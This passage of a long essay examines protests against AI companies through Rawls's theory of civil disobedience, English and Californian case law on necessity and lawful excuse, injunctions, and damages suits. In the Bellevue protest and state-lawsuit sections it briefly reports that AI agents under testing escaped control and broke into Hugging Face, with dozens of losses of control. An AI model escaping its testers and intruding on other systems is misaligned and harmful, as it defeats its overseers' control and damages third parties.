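The argument about returns also assumes that shareholders want only money. The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that managers should make as much money as they can within the law and ethical custom, and let shareholders spend the profits on good causes themselves. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales replied in 2017 that this does not work when the harm is part of how the company earns its profit. Shareholders who dislike pollution may have to spend more on cleaning it up than the company saved by polluting. Hart and Zingales concluded that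 managers should ask shareholders what they want, which may not be only a higher share price.

Their argument applies especially well to AI because nobody could use the dividends to undo a catastrophe. It gives protesters a reason to address shareholders as people with moral views, much as Rawls's protesters address voters. But when votes are counted by share, rich owners still have most of the say, and at Alphabet two men can decide the outcome.

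### Owners who would have agreed

Some English climate protesters told juries that a company's owners already supported them. In April 2021, nine women from Extinction Rebellion used hammers and chisels to break windows at the London headquarters of HSBC, a bank that finances fossil fuels. They caused about £500,000 of damage. A jury at Southwark Crown Court acquitted them in November 2023.

Their defence came from the Criminal Damage Act 1971, which gives people a lawful excuse if they believed that those entitled to consent to the damage would have consented had they known of it "and its circumstances". The belief must be honest but need not be reasonable. The defence would ordinarily cover someone who breaks a parked car's window to free an overheating child, believing that the owner would approve. The women argued that HSBC's owners would have approved if they had properly understood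 the climate crisis and the bank's part in it.

Rawls's protesters ask the majority to reconsider and wait for the answer. The defence is a strange version of this appeal to conscience, because it lets protesters answer for their audience. It also depends on the owners not knowing the facts. The car's owner doesn't know about the child, but HSBC's directors had read about climate change and lent the money anyway. They may have been wrong, but more information about the windows would not have changed their minds.

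It is also unclear who the owners were. A company owns its building, and its shareholders own shares in the company. An HSBC shareholder who took a hammer to the bank's lobby would be damaging someone else's property. The directors and the managers they appoint have the power to consent to damage, so the shareholders' opinions were relevant only if the defendants honestly believed that shareholders had that power.

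The Court of Appeal narrowed the defence in March 2024, in *Attorney General's Reference No. 1 of 2023*. The Attorney General had asked for a ruling on the law after a jury acquitted a different climate protester. Such a ruling cannot reverse an acquittal, but it binds judges in later trials. The court held that the "circumstances" must be those of the damage itself, which can include the fact that it was part of a protest but not the merits, urgency or importance of the cause.

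Protesters therefore cannot use this defence to put evidence about climate change before a jury, and a judge should withdraw the defence if they offer nothing else. The same would apply to someone who broke an AI company's window in London and wanted to call experts on the dangers of AI. The defence never covered people who only sat in a lobby, because it applies to damage, not trespass.

Critics object that Parliament made honest belief the test and left it to juries, and that the court has now narrowed what the belief can be about. They have a point about the wording, since "circumstances" is a broad term, but the court's reading fits the purpose of the defence better. A driver whose car window was broken to rescue a child only has to learn that fact to be grateful, while a banker who finds a leaflet beside a broken window has to adopt the protester's politics before agreeing to the damage.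 Nearly any vandal with a cause could claim to expect the owner to do that.

Protesters can also seek support from shareholders they think agree with them. In May 2021, a month after the women broke the windows, more than 99 per cent of the votes cast by HSBC's shareholders supported a plan to stop financing coal by 2030 in richer countries and by 2040 elsewhere. The bank had settled the terms with campaigning investors in March, so the broken windows cannot explain the result.

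## When is a protest at a company an appeal to the government?

Staff and shareholders can change only their own company, so protesters who want every AI developer to slow down need a law. Many still protest at a company, perhaps because reporters notice people blocking a door sooner than they notice a letter to a committee.

A protest at a company may fit Rawls's theory if it is addressed to the government. Rawls accepted indirect disobedience, in which protesters break a law they do not object to in order to oppose something else. People who trespass in a developer's lobby because the government has failed to regulate AI are doing this, much like people who sit down in a road to oppose a war. On this reading, they are addressing voters and legislators, who have a power to act that staff and most shareholders lack. This requires treating the lack of regulation as a government policy, though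 it is doubtful that a legislature that has passed no law has decided anything. Treating it as a policy is still more plausible than treating a board of directors as the majority that Rawls thought civil disobedience addresses.

### Would a change at the company be enough?

One test of whom protesters are addressing is whether they would be satisfied if the company changed but the law did not. Suppose a group occupies a company's lobby to demand independent audits of new AI models, and the company agrees but Congress does nothing. If the group is satisfied, it was addressing the company. If it objects that rival firms still don't have to be audited and that the company could fire its auditor next year, it wanted a law requiring audits.

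A campaign can appeal to companies in each town and to the government overall, as the lunch-counter sit-ins did. Woolworth's began serving Black customers at its Greensboro counter in July 1960, and the students ended their protest there although no law had changed, so they had been addressing the store. But the movement continued elsewhere until Congress passed Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bound the owners who would never have desegregated on their own.

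The test has weaknesses. It relies on a hypothetical question, and people in the same crowd may answer it differently, as the protesters in Anthropic's doorway probably would have. Some people would accept either outcome because they only want a certain model never to exist. Others may give a convenient answer, since it is easy to add "and Congress must act" to a banner. A group's actions elsewhere are better evidence. If its members also write to legislators and attend hearings, they probably want a law.

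A protest can pass this test and still be unjustified. People who occupy a drug company's lobby to demand a ban on vaccines are appealing to the government, but their case for a ban is bad.

### Is it fair to use a company as a stage?

If protesters target a company only to get the government's attention, it is hard to see why the company should bear the burden. Its managers can say that they have broken no law, that the protesters' quarrel is with Congress, and that the protesters are using their building to get on the news. Lim's train passengers had the same complaint, because protesters burdened them only to attract attention. The rule against treating people merely as a means doesn't directly protect the company, which is not a person, but it does protect the company's receptionists.

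Protesters have a good case for calling a protest at a company an appeal to the government when the company has helped to keep the law as it is. Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site, reported that OpenAI had pushed to ban states from writing their own AI rules. A company that does this is taking part in the debate over the law. The case is weaker against a company that has asked for regulation, as Anthropic's chief executive has. Such a company may still profit from the lack of rules, but so does almost any business in a lightly regulated industry.

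Even a company that has done nothing wrong has to put up with some disruption from protests. Shops lose customers when a march closes the street, and few people think that the marchers wrong the shopkeepers. Protesters can reasonably ask a company to accept about that much disruption, such as a noisy afternoon or a lobby out of use for two hours, but not to lose a week's work so that they can address the government. To justify a loss that large, they would have to show that the company itself is doing something wrong, and it would then be a target of the protest as well as its location. Reading a protest at a company as an appeal to the government therefore brings it closer to Rawls's account of civil disobedience, but also limits how much disruption it can justify.

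Protesters also need a reason to choose private premises over legislators' offices. Better press coverage is a rather weak reason for trespassing. They have a stronger reason if the site is part of what they are protesting.

### Five protests

The test gives different results for five recent protests, and only some of them involved breaking the law.

| Protest | Main demand | Could the company alone satisfy it? | Did protesters break the law? |
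|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Washington office, 10 August 2026 | Politicians should "Dump Big Tech" | No | Apparently: police arrested 13 for unlawful entry |
| OpenAI's Bellevue office, 14 August 2026 | Same campaign, with a complaint about rogue AI agents | Partly | Only if they stayed after being told to leave |
| "Freeze AI Now", 20 October 2026 | A pause while the public and Congress set rules | No | No |
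| Google DeepMind, London, 30 June 2025 | Google should keep its safety commitments | Yes | No |
| Stop AI, San Francisco | A permanent international ban on AI development | No | Yes at OpenAI's doors, no at City Hall |

The Washington occupation comes closest to Rawls's account. Closing OpenAI's lobbying office would have left most of the students' complaint unresolved. One organiser, Raya Gupta, summed up that complaint as "our elections keep getting bought by Big Tech". According to Common Dreams, Leading the Future, a political committee that supports the AI industry, was expected to spend $200 million on the midterm elections. The occupation followed a training session for students run by the climate group Sunrise Movement, the anti-AI group QuitGPT and the Young Democratic Socialists of America. Congress was in recess, and Wilkins reports that the organisers planned actions in more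 than 20 states that month.

This complaint also fits Rawls's first condition better than most complaints about AI. An equal say in elections is close to the basic liberties he wanted to protect, and people can see the problem without predicting what future AI systems will do. Gupta also mentioned jobs and drinking water, which Rawls would have left to ordinary politics. The occupation lasted two hours, which is about as much disruption as protesters can ask a company to bear when their appeal is to the government.

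Four days later, protesters in hot pink "AI agent" vests took balloons into the lobby of OpenAI's Bellevue building and sang "Happy Rogue Day to OpenAI", as Bishop reports. The joke was presumably about an incident in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI could have addressed that complaint on its own by testing more safely, but it could not have met the campaign's demand on politicians. The legal position is also less clear than in Washington. Walking into a lobby open to visitors is normally lawful, and usually becomes trespass only when people refuse to leave.

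According to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026), Irreplaceable, a non-profit founded by climate activists and leaders of unions and civil rights organisations, organised the "Freeze AI Now" rallies in 50 American cities and on college campuses. A voluntary pause by every developer would have met half of the demand, because the organisers also wanted the public and Congress to use the pause to write rules. About two dozen people stood outside OpenAI's San Francisco office with signs such as "We Didn't Elect Big Tech". They appealed to the public and Congress from outside the company without trespassing, so anyone who trespasses for the same cause should be able to explain what trespassing adds.

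PauseAI's protest at Google DeepMind's London office was addressed to the company. Protesters staged a mock trial outside the office, and their complaint was that Google had broken its word. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google had signed commitments that included being open about how it assesses its models for serious risks. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it published the safety information only weeks later. Google said the first release had been experimental. PauseAI's first protest, by contrast, was outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, a site that suggests an appeal to lawmakers (Fortune, 2026).

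Google could have met this demand without any new law, so the protest doesn't fit the reading in which the company is only a stage for an appeal to the government. A sit-in in DeepMind's lobby would have fallen outside Rawls's definition of civil disobedience. But the protesters had what Rawls thought civil disobedients needed, an audience that already accepted their principle. Google had promised to be open about safety, so they only had to persuade it that it had not kept its promise. Google had made that promise at a summit that the British government co-hosted, and the protest had become partly an appeal to the state by the time about sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter making the same complaint.

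Stop AI's members have blocked the doors of AI companies since 2024. In the summer of 2026 Wynd Kaufmyn, an organiser convicted by a jury over one of those blockades, said the group was turning from executives to the legislators in San Francisco's City Hall. "They're the ones that need to stop those companies," she said, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. No company could grant the permanent international ban the group wants, so by the test the blockades were already appeals to governments, even when the protesters addressed executives.

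Kaufmyn's remark makes the blockades harder to defend. If legislators were the people who needed to act, it is unclear why protesters had to keep OpenAI's staff out of their office. The city's supervisors are also a slightly odd audience, since they cannot ban AI development outside the city, though they can pass resolutions and put pressure on state and federal politicians. The turn to legislators was also incomplete, because Stop AI's co-founder Guido Reichstadter was among those arrested at Anthropic's doors in November.

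### What governments can do now

Protesters who appeal to a government have to take account of what it is already doing. In mid-September 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the floor of the House of Representatives. By early December, members of Congress had put forward three proposals that were more ambitious, none of which is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

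Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the loosest of the three bills and sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft and the only one with a Republican backer. It would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models do unintended things to outsiders. It would also let the regulator limit how fast a company's models become more capable and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research.

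None of the three would override stronger state laws. The sponsors of the original FRONTIER Act in July wanted uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

State officials can act without waiting for Congress. California's elected attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and later subpoenaed OpenAI (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the company, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

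Bonta argues that this makes the company a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms the community at large. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he calls risky. *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (YAC News, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI told it about more than 80 losses of control during testing but had publicly reported only 27. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards. The court has not yet decided any of this. The Florida Attorney General's Office had already sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, relying partly on the state's law against unfair trade practices.

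Google DeepMind is based in London, but the regulator with the most power over its models is in Brussels. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it in the EU, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Alphabet's revenue was more than $400 billion in 2025, so a fine for Google could reach about $12 billion. The rules cover models that Google offers in the EU, wherever it trains them, but mostly don't apply to research before a model goes on the market.

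British regulators have weaker tools. The government's AI Security Institute tests advanced AI models, but companies give it access voluntarily and it cannot forbid a release. The Information Commissioner can fine a company for misusing personal data, and the Competition and Markets Authority can act against misleading claims to consumers, but neither is responsible for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to train.

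### Does an available regulator rule out disobedience?

Rawls wants protesters to try legal means first. Whether they have met this condition depends on what they are demanding, because a regulator may be able to deal with one complaint but not another.

Three days after California sued OpenAI, protesters blocked the doors of Anthropic. Katsuyama (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* that AI researchers were among those protesting there that day. The lawsuit did little for those who wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, because it concerned another company and the safeguards around its tests. They probably couldn't have brought a similar case themselves, since California lets a private person sue over a public nuisance only if it has harmed them in some special way. Most people can only ask an official to sue.

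On that day they could also have said that no bill in Congress directly addressed recursive self-improvement. Two weeks later, there was a draft bill, the SAFE AI Act, that would allow a regulator to stop it. The draft is a long way from a vote, but it is evidence that legislators can be persuaded. Someone who blocked the same doors in December to make Congress act would therefore have had a weaker case than the people who did it in November.

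If any draft bill counted against protesters, legislators could exploit that by publishing drafts and never voting on them. A bill should count against them only while it is advancing, for instance when a committee is holding hearings or has set a date for a vote. The eleven bills that had stalled by September gave protesters a fair reason for impatience, and Congress has not yet done better with the new proposals.

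Protesters need not have tried every legal route themselves. Rawls's condition is about how the majority responds, so other people's requests count too. On 16 September a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund sent the Senate a letter asking for mandatory safety standards set by the government. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation signed and published the letter (ARI, 2026).

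On 10 August, the day of the Washington occupation, 28 members of Congress led by Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, also demanded that OpenAI release its logs of the Hugging Face incident, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident* (2026). Casar asked the Speaker of the House for open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. In a later letter, he complained that OpenAI had not supplied the information the members wanted. The students could not have known when they sat down that OpenAI would not supply it. They could point out that Congress had passed nothing, but at least one official channel had only just opened.

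A long delay before a law takes effect can give protesters a reason not to wait for it. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in March 2027, most of its measures would take effect in September 2028. That would be too late if AI agents became dangerous as soon as Amodei has warned they might. But the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the Act passed. Protesters worried about the delay could also press Congress to make the other measures take effect sooner, which is a smaller demand than a ban and easier to grant.

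When PauseAI protested at DeepMind in June 2025, Google's promise was voluntary and no regulator could enforce it, so the protesters could do little beyond asking. Now that the European Commission can demand safety documents from Google, anyone who occupied DeepMind's lobby over missing documents would have to explain why they had not gone to the Commission first. They might have a good reason, since the AI Act gives companies that build on a model a formal right to complain about its developer, while members of the public can write to the Commission but cannot oblige it to act. British protesters would also be relying on a regulator that answers to other countries' voters. If the Commission investigated and did nothing, the protesters' complaint would be mainly against the Commission, and its offices would be a better place to protest than DeepMind's.

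## What happens in court, and must protesters accept it?

When regulators do nothing and protesters block a company's door, the dispute usually goes next to a judge. Rawls expected civil disobedients to show their fidelity to law by accepting the court's decision, but he had a public prosecutor and a criminal sentence in mind. A company can also sue to forbid further protests or to claim damages for past ones, and it is less obvious that protesters must accept those rulings in the same spirit.

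### A padlock on a Saturday

On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI chained and locked the front doors of OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and sat down in front of them. The offices were closed for the weekend. KQED reports that Guido Reichstadter, just before he locked the door, claimed a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to their lives. Sam Kirchner, another founder of the group, invited onlookers to join what he called an act of civil disobedience.

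OpenAI called the police. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026), officers told the protesters that they were on private property and could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. The protesters refused, so the officers cited them and cut the chain.

The chain could have prevented hundreds of hours of work at OpenAI on a weekday, but on a Saturday it prevented almost none and could not have slowed the development of AI. Reichstadter described the blockade as stopping a threat, but its main effect was to show that the protesters would accept arrest, which made it more like a sit-in than it appeared.

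Prosecutors charged Reichstadter, Kirchner and Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught at City College of San Francisco for forty years, but only Kaufmyn went on trial in June 2026. Kirchner had left the group and missed a hearing in November 2025, and a judge had issued a warrant for his arrest. On the day of that hearing, OpenAI locked down its offices over threats that the authorities believed he had made. Reichstadter went to jail in December 2025 for allegedly breaking an order to stay away from OpenAI, after announcing on social media that he would go back.

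Kaufmyn faced four misdemeanour charges: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at a riot. The last charge sounds worse than what happened, because the same section of California's penal code also covers people who stay at an unlawful assembly after being warned to leave.

None of the three denied blocking the door. They wanted a jury to hear about the danger of AI, and they tried to make Sam Altman testify about it. In November 2025 someone from their defence team served him with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre. A judge quashed the subpoena in December, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. The defence did get Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and one of the best-known researchers to warn about advanced AI, as an expert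 witness.

The jury convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts. San Francisco District Attorney Brooke Jenkins announced the verdict on 9 June and said it rejected the idea that protesters may "endanger public safety as a means to an end". Two weeks later, Gazetteer SF reported that the judge, Michael Begert, had sentenced Kaufmyn to fourteen days in jail, of which she would serve seven, and to fines and fees that she could settle with 128 hours of community service. He also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, said that Begert had dismissed, on First Amendment grounds, the charge of interfering with a business, and that the defence would challenge the stay-away order. Gazetteer SF did not report any appeal against the other three convictions.

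Kaufmyn could have received up to a year in jail. International Business Times UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026) reports that she began her sentence on 14 August and is believed to be the first person jailed for protesting against AI. That is true only of people serving a sentence, since Reichstadter had already been jailed awaiting trial.

Her conduct fits Rawls's account fairly well. She acted openly and told reporters before the trial that she would accept the consequences. Rawls also allows protesters to contest the charge, and she did, arguing that she had acted to prevent something much worse.

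### Necessity in California

The necessity defence is the legal claim that a crime was excused because it was done to prevent a greater harm. It does not deny the crime. California's courts treat it as a public decision not to punish somebody who did commit one, and they keep it narrow. The state's Court of Appeal set out the requirements in April 2026, in the Animal Legal & Historical Center's *People v. Hsiung* (2026). The defendant must have broken the law:

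- to prevent a significant evil;
- with no adequate alternative;
- without creating a greater danger than the one avoided;
- in the good-faith belief that it was necessary;
- when that belief was objectively reasonable;
- without having substantially contributed to the emergency.

If the defendant lacks substantial evidence on any of these, the judge can refuse to put the defence to the jury. If the judge allows it, the defendant still has to convince the jury that the defence is more likely true than not.

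Extinction is plainly a significant evil if the risk is real, but the necessity defence also requires that the state's own policy recognise the evil. In 1991 a California court refused the defence to a protester who had committed crimes outside an abortion clinic, because abortion was a protected right. Another court refused it in 2001 to someone who kept dozens of cats to save them from being put down, because state law expressly allowed that killing. Nobody has a comparable right to build an AI system, and a California law of 2025 requires the largest developers to publish how they deal with catastrophic risks. A prosecutor could answer that the same law lets those developers keep building. The protesters have the stronger argument, since requiring companies to manage a danger doesn't authorise it in the way that state law authorised killing the cats.

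The words "to prevent" are harder to satisfy. A padlock on an empty office prevents nothing, and even on a Monday it would have delayed one developer by a few hours at most. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a federal appeals court in the same city considered protesters who had occupied a tax office in Arizona over American policy in El Salvador. It held that indirect disobedience can never qualify for the necessity defence. That ruling excludes nearly everything an outsider can do against a company.

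*Schoon* doesn't bind California's state courts, and one of its reasons is weaker when the protest targets a company. The court said that a policy Congress had lawfully adopted could not count as a harm. OpenAI's plans are not a policy of Congress, so protesters who call them a harm are not asking a judge to overrule the legislature. The court also reasoned that an indirect protest is unlikely to stop the harm by itself, and that protesters always have a legal alternative because Congress can change the law. Those reasons apply equally to protests against companies.

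A judge applying the second requirement would probably say the same in a case about AI, because the protesters could have demonstrated on the pavement or gone to their representatives or the state attorney general. They can reply that these alternatives don't work, and the requirement does include the word "adequate". But agreeing with them would mean finding that the democratic process had failed, which judges are understandably reluctant to do in a trespass case.

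The third and fourth requirements are easier to meet. People sitting in front of a closed office create little danger, unless the chain traps somebody inside. Kaufmyn's week in jail makes her sincerity hard to doubt. In Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, she gave a long list of reasons from jail, including surveillance, lost jobs and the war in Gaza as well as extinction. The list doesn't make her less sincere, but most of the items on it are not emergencies that anyone could end by blocking an office door.

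Her belief also had to be reasonable. A witness like Russell can help with this, since many experts, including senior staff at the companies, think the danger is real. But a defendant must reasonably believe that breaking the law was necessary to avert the danger, and an AI expert has no special knowledge of that. Judges also differ on how much of this evidence to allow. In Elon Musk's civil suit against OpenAI, a federal judge limited Russell's testimony to "the risks I've found credible", which did not include extinction, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios*.

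The last requirement favours outsiders such as Kaufmyn, who did nothing to bring about the danger she feared. An engineer who had spent three years training the models before chaining the door would probably understand the danger better, but might have contributed substantially to the emergency and could lose the defence for that reason.

### Hens, ducks and emergencies

Wayne Hsiung's appeal shows how California's courts treat protesters who have prepared carefully. Hsiung, a lawyer, co-founded Direct Action Everywhere, whose members enter farms without permission, film the animals and carry away those they think need a vet. In May 2018 he and several hundred others went to Sunrise Farms, an egg producer in Sonoma County with about 800,000 hens. In June 2019 activists entered a duck farm nearby, and some locked themselves by the neck to the processing line. The line started moving, and workers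 stopped it just in time. Hsiung disagreed with that tactic and did not take part, but he had advised the activists and led a vigil outside.

He had first taken his evidence to the district attorney and the sheriff, who did nothing. He also carried a law professor's written opinion that rescuing the animals would be lawful. The trial judge ruled that necessity did not cover harm to animals and that a planned action was not a response to immediate danger. In November 2023 the jury convicted him of conspiracy and two kinds of trespass, and he served about half of a 90-day sentence.

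The Court of Appeal agreed that Hsiung could not use the necessity defence, but for only one of the trial judge's reasons, the lack of an emergency. Simpson quotes the court's list of his preparations, which included legal advice, a vet's opinion, training and biohazard suits, in *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case*, a law firm's article for farm owners. The court was also troubled that he had not used a state procedure that lets private people complain of cruelty and get officials to act. However, it found that California has a clear public policy against cruelty to animals, and Local News Matters (2026) reports the activists' view that the court had refused to exclude animals from the defence altogether.

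This is a problem for anyone who plans a protest, as almost all civil disobedients do. Rawls wants protesters to give fair notice, and the civil rights movement trained students for weeks before their sit-ins. The court treated such preparation as evidence that the defendant had time to act legally, so someone who broke down a door on impulse might have a better claim than someone who had trained for a peaceful sit-in.

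The reasoning is still sound for most crimes, since a person who can organise a conference around a rescue can usually also write to an official. It works less well when the harm would be irreversible. If a flood will reach a town in a month but the gates can only be closed today, closing them is already urgent. Lawyers supporting Hsiung make a similar argument in *Can you trespass to save a chicken?* (Roemer, 2026), where one says that cruelty does not stop being an emergency because it is ongoing. Kaufmyn put the risk of extinction within one to three years. A court that accepted the flood argument could call that an emergency, but she would still have to show that her padlock was a way of preventing extinction.

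Hsiung won on another point. Some crimes, such as staying after being told to leave, require only that people meant to do what they did. Others also require a further aim, such as interfering with a business. The court held that an honest mistake about the law can be a defence to the second kind, so the jury should have heard why Hsiung thought necessity made his trespass lawful. It reversed two of the convictions and upheld the one for refusing to leave.

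The attorney general's office objected that this lets defendants excuse themselves by their own sense of justice. "In short, a belief in necessity is now a defense," wrote Seth Schalit, one of its lawyers. The ruling is a little narrower than that, because the defendant must be sincerely mistaken about what the law permits. But Schalit has a point, because a person who chains a door to stop a company's work intends to stop the work, whatever they think the law says. Both sides asked the California Supreme Court to review the decision.

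### What did Kaufmyn's jury decide?

Kaufmyn's trial began a month after the Hsiung ruling, which bound Begert, the trial judge. One of her charges was the same trespass offence for which the court had just reversed Hsiung's conviction. This makes it harder to tell what Begert allowed. *הראשונה בעולם* (ynet, 2026) reports that the jury was not persuaded that her fear justified breaking the law, which suggests that he let the jurors consider necessity. Russell's testimony also suggests this, since a forecast about AI has no bearing on whether somebody sat in a doorway. But Begert could also have ruled necessity out and admitted the testimony only as evidence of what she honestly believed.

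In either case, the jury heard some of her reasons and convicted her anyway, so the verdict cannot be explained by a judge keeping the subject out of court. But it is weak evidence of what the jurors thought about AI, because they could have believed that the danger was real and that a padlock did nothing to reduce it.

At about the same time, another jury in the same court heard similar arguments in the trial of seven people accused of blocking the Golden Gate Bridge in 2024 to protest against American military support for Israel. Local News Matters reports that the first two to testify relied on necessity. They also went to jail, according to KALW's *Pro-Palestine protestors get jail time for 2024 Golden Gate Bridge demonstration* (2026). Their supporters put the cost of the trial at up to $650,000, and their lawyers accused the district attorney of punishing all kinds of dissent. Protesters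 in San Francisco evidently risk jail whether they protest against a government on a public bridge or against a company at its premises, though a company also has remedies of its own.

### Orders against persons unknown

A company can ask a civil judge for an injunction against a protest, as General Motors did at Flint. The injunction can forbid the protest before it happens, whereas a prosecutor acts after a crime. Anyone who breaks the order is in contempt of court, which in England is punishable by up to two years in prison. People covered by an injunction there can therefore go to prison for a trespass that would not usually be a crime, and a judge decides the case without a jury.

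English judges also grant such orders against "persons unknown". These orders bind people who were not at the hearing and may not yet have planned to protest. Cuadrilla, a company drilling for shale gas in Lancashire, obtained one in 2018 that banned trespass on the site, obstruction of the entrance and some kinds of pressure on suppliers. Three protesters then blocked the entrance, and a judge gave them suspended prison sentences.

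In *Cuadrilla v Persons Unknown* (2020), the Court of Appeal upheld findings of contempt against protesters but cut the longest sentence from two months to four weeks. The protesters had argued that parts of the order were unclear because they depended on what people intended, but the court thought ordinary people understand what it means to intend something. Lord Justice Leggatt reasoned that conscience morally distinguishes protesters from ordinary lawbreakers, and that protesters who otherwise obey the law usually need less punishment to deter them. He added that a judge can use the hearing to explain why citizens of a democracy should respect the rights of people they disagree with. But he warned that protesters who go beyond persuasion and obstruct lawful work in defiance of a court order cannot expect their motives to keep them out of prison.

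The government had stopped fracking in England two months earlier, after earth tremors at Cuadrilla's site, so the protesters were still under suspended sentences for obstructing work that the state no longer allowed. Leggatt's reasoning does not depend on the protesters being wrong about fracking, and it shouldn't. If an order bound only people with bad arguments, everyone would think themselves exempt.

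Defying an injunction raises a harder question about fidelity to law than trespassing does, because the protester disobeys a court's order about that particular dispute rather than a general rule. Martin Luther King obeyed a federal injunction at Albany, Georgia, in 1962. The next year he marched in Birmingham in defiance of an Alabama court's order, which he regarded as a misuse of the legal process to preserve segregation, and he went to jail for it. In *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), the US Supreme Court upheld the punishments by five votes to four, holding that the marchers should have challenged the order in court before breaking it. California, by contrast, lets people who disobey an invalid order raise its invalidity in their defence.

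King's example suggests that someone can openly defy an injunction and still show fidelity to law when the order itself is part of the injustice. This is harder to say of the order Reichstadter allegedly broke, which required one man to keep away from one building and left him free to protest almost anywhere else, including at other AI companies. An order like Cuadrilla's, which a company drafts and which covers strangers, deserves more suspicion. Judges should at least check that it forbids only what was already unlawful.

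Montague (2026), in *Prison 'used more' for climate, genocide activists*, reports that researchers counted 286 climate and Palestine protesters imprisoned in Britain since 2019 through criminal sentences, contempt proceedings or detention before trial. In the 256 cases they could verify, the time totalled 136 years, or a little over six months each. Many were held before trial for longer than their eventual sentence. One of the report's two publishers, Defend Our Juries, campaigns on behalf of such protesters, but the researchers' complaint about contempt is consistent with how injunctions work.

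### A bill from the pipeline company

Companies can also sue for damages, and the largest recent case arose from the protests against the Dakota Access oil pipeline at Standing Rock in 2016 and 2017. Energy Transfer, the company behind the pipeline, sued Greenpeace, which said it had played only a small part in protests led by Native Americans. In March 2025 a North Dakota jury ordered three Greenpeace organisations to pay more than $660 million. The judge, James Gion, cut the total to about $345 million that October, and in February 2026 he said he would order Greenpeace to pay it. Greenpeace said it could not pay and would seek a new trial and, if necessary, appeal to the state's Supreme Court.

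Besides trespass, much of the case concerned Energy Transfer's claims that Greenpeace had defamed it, for example by saying that it had desecrated burial grounds, and had damaged its relations with banks. Greenpeace organisations were therefore liable partly for things they had said and partly for supporting what other people did.

Many American states, including California but not North Dakota, have laws that let a defendant get a lawsuit over public speech thrown out early. If an AI company sued protesters in California over a leaflet, they might end the case quickly. They could not do this if the company sued over a chained door, because the law does not protect plainly illegal conduct.

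Civil judgments can also ruin people who did very little. Suppose that thirty protesters chain an office shut for a day and cost the company £120,000. An equal share would be £4,000, but people who commit such a wrong together are normally each liable for the whole amount. The company can therefore collect all of it from the one protester who owns a house, who would then have to seek the others' shares from them. In the United States, bankruptcy often does not cancel debts for deliberate injury, so a protester there can owe the money for decades.

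### Does fidelity to law cover damages?

Damages come from the same legal system as jail, and protesters who respect only the judgments they can afford do not seem to respect the law as a whole. This argument is right about evasion, because a protester who hides money from the court or lies about who took part has given up the openness that made the protest civil.

Rawls wanted protesters to accept punishment as a sign of sincerity, and a week in jail or a fine of a month's wages is enough to show it. Taking the house of someone who has already lost their savings proves nothing more about their sincerity. Protesters can show respect for the law by turning up in court, telling the truth, obeying its orders and appealing. Using every legal means to reduce what they owe, including bankruptcy where it is available, is consistent with fidelity to law.

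The duty to accept punishment also rests on an old bargain, which Lord Hoffmann described in a 2006 House of Lords case about protests at a British air base before the Iraq war. Protesters act with a sense of proportion and accept the penalties. In return, police and prosecutors show restraint, and magistrates take the protesters' conscientious motives into account in sentencing. Kaufmyn's case roughly followed this pattern, as she faced up to a year in jail and served a week.

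The company is not a party to this bargain. It has no duty to consider the public interest when it decides whether to sue, and a court assessing damages looks at what the company lost and gives little weight to why. The offence for which the appeal court upheld Hsiung's conviction carries at most six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. A claim for lost work has no such limit, and the amount depends more on the size of the company than on the seriousness of the wrong.

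A company can still act as if it had joined the bargain. General Motors took back the Flint strikers without penalty as part of the settlement, and a company that wants to seem reasonable may choose not to bankrupt a retired teacher. But this leaves protesters dependent on their opponent's goodwill. A better remedy would be a law limiting what individuals can owe for a nonviolent protest to the loss they personally caused and could have foreseen. Until legislators pass one, protesters have to obey the judgment, but nothing in Rawls's argument requires them to consider it fair.

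### Who pays for the cabin?

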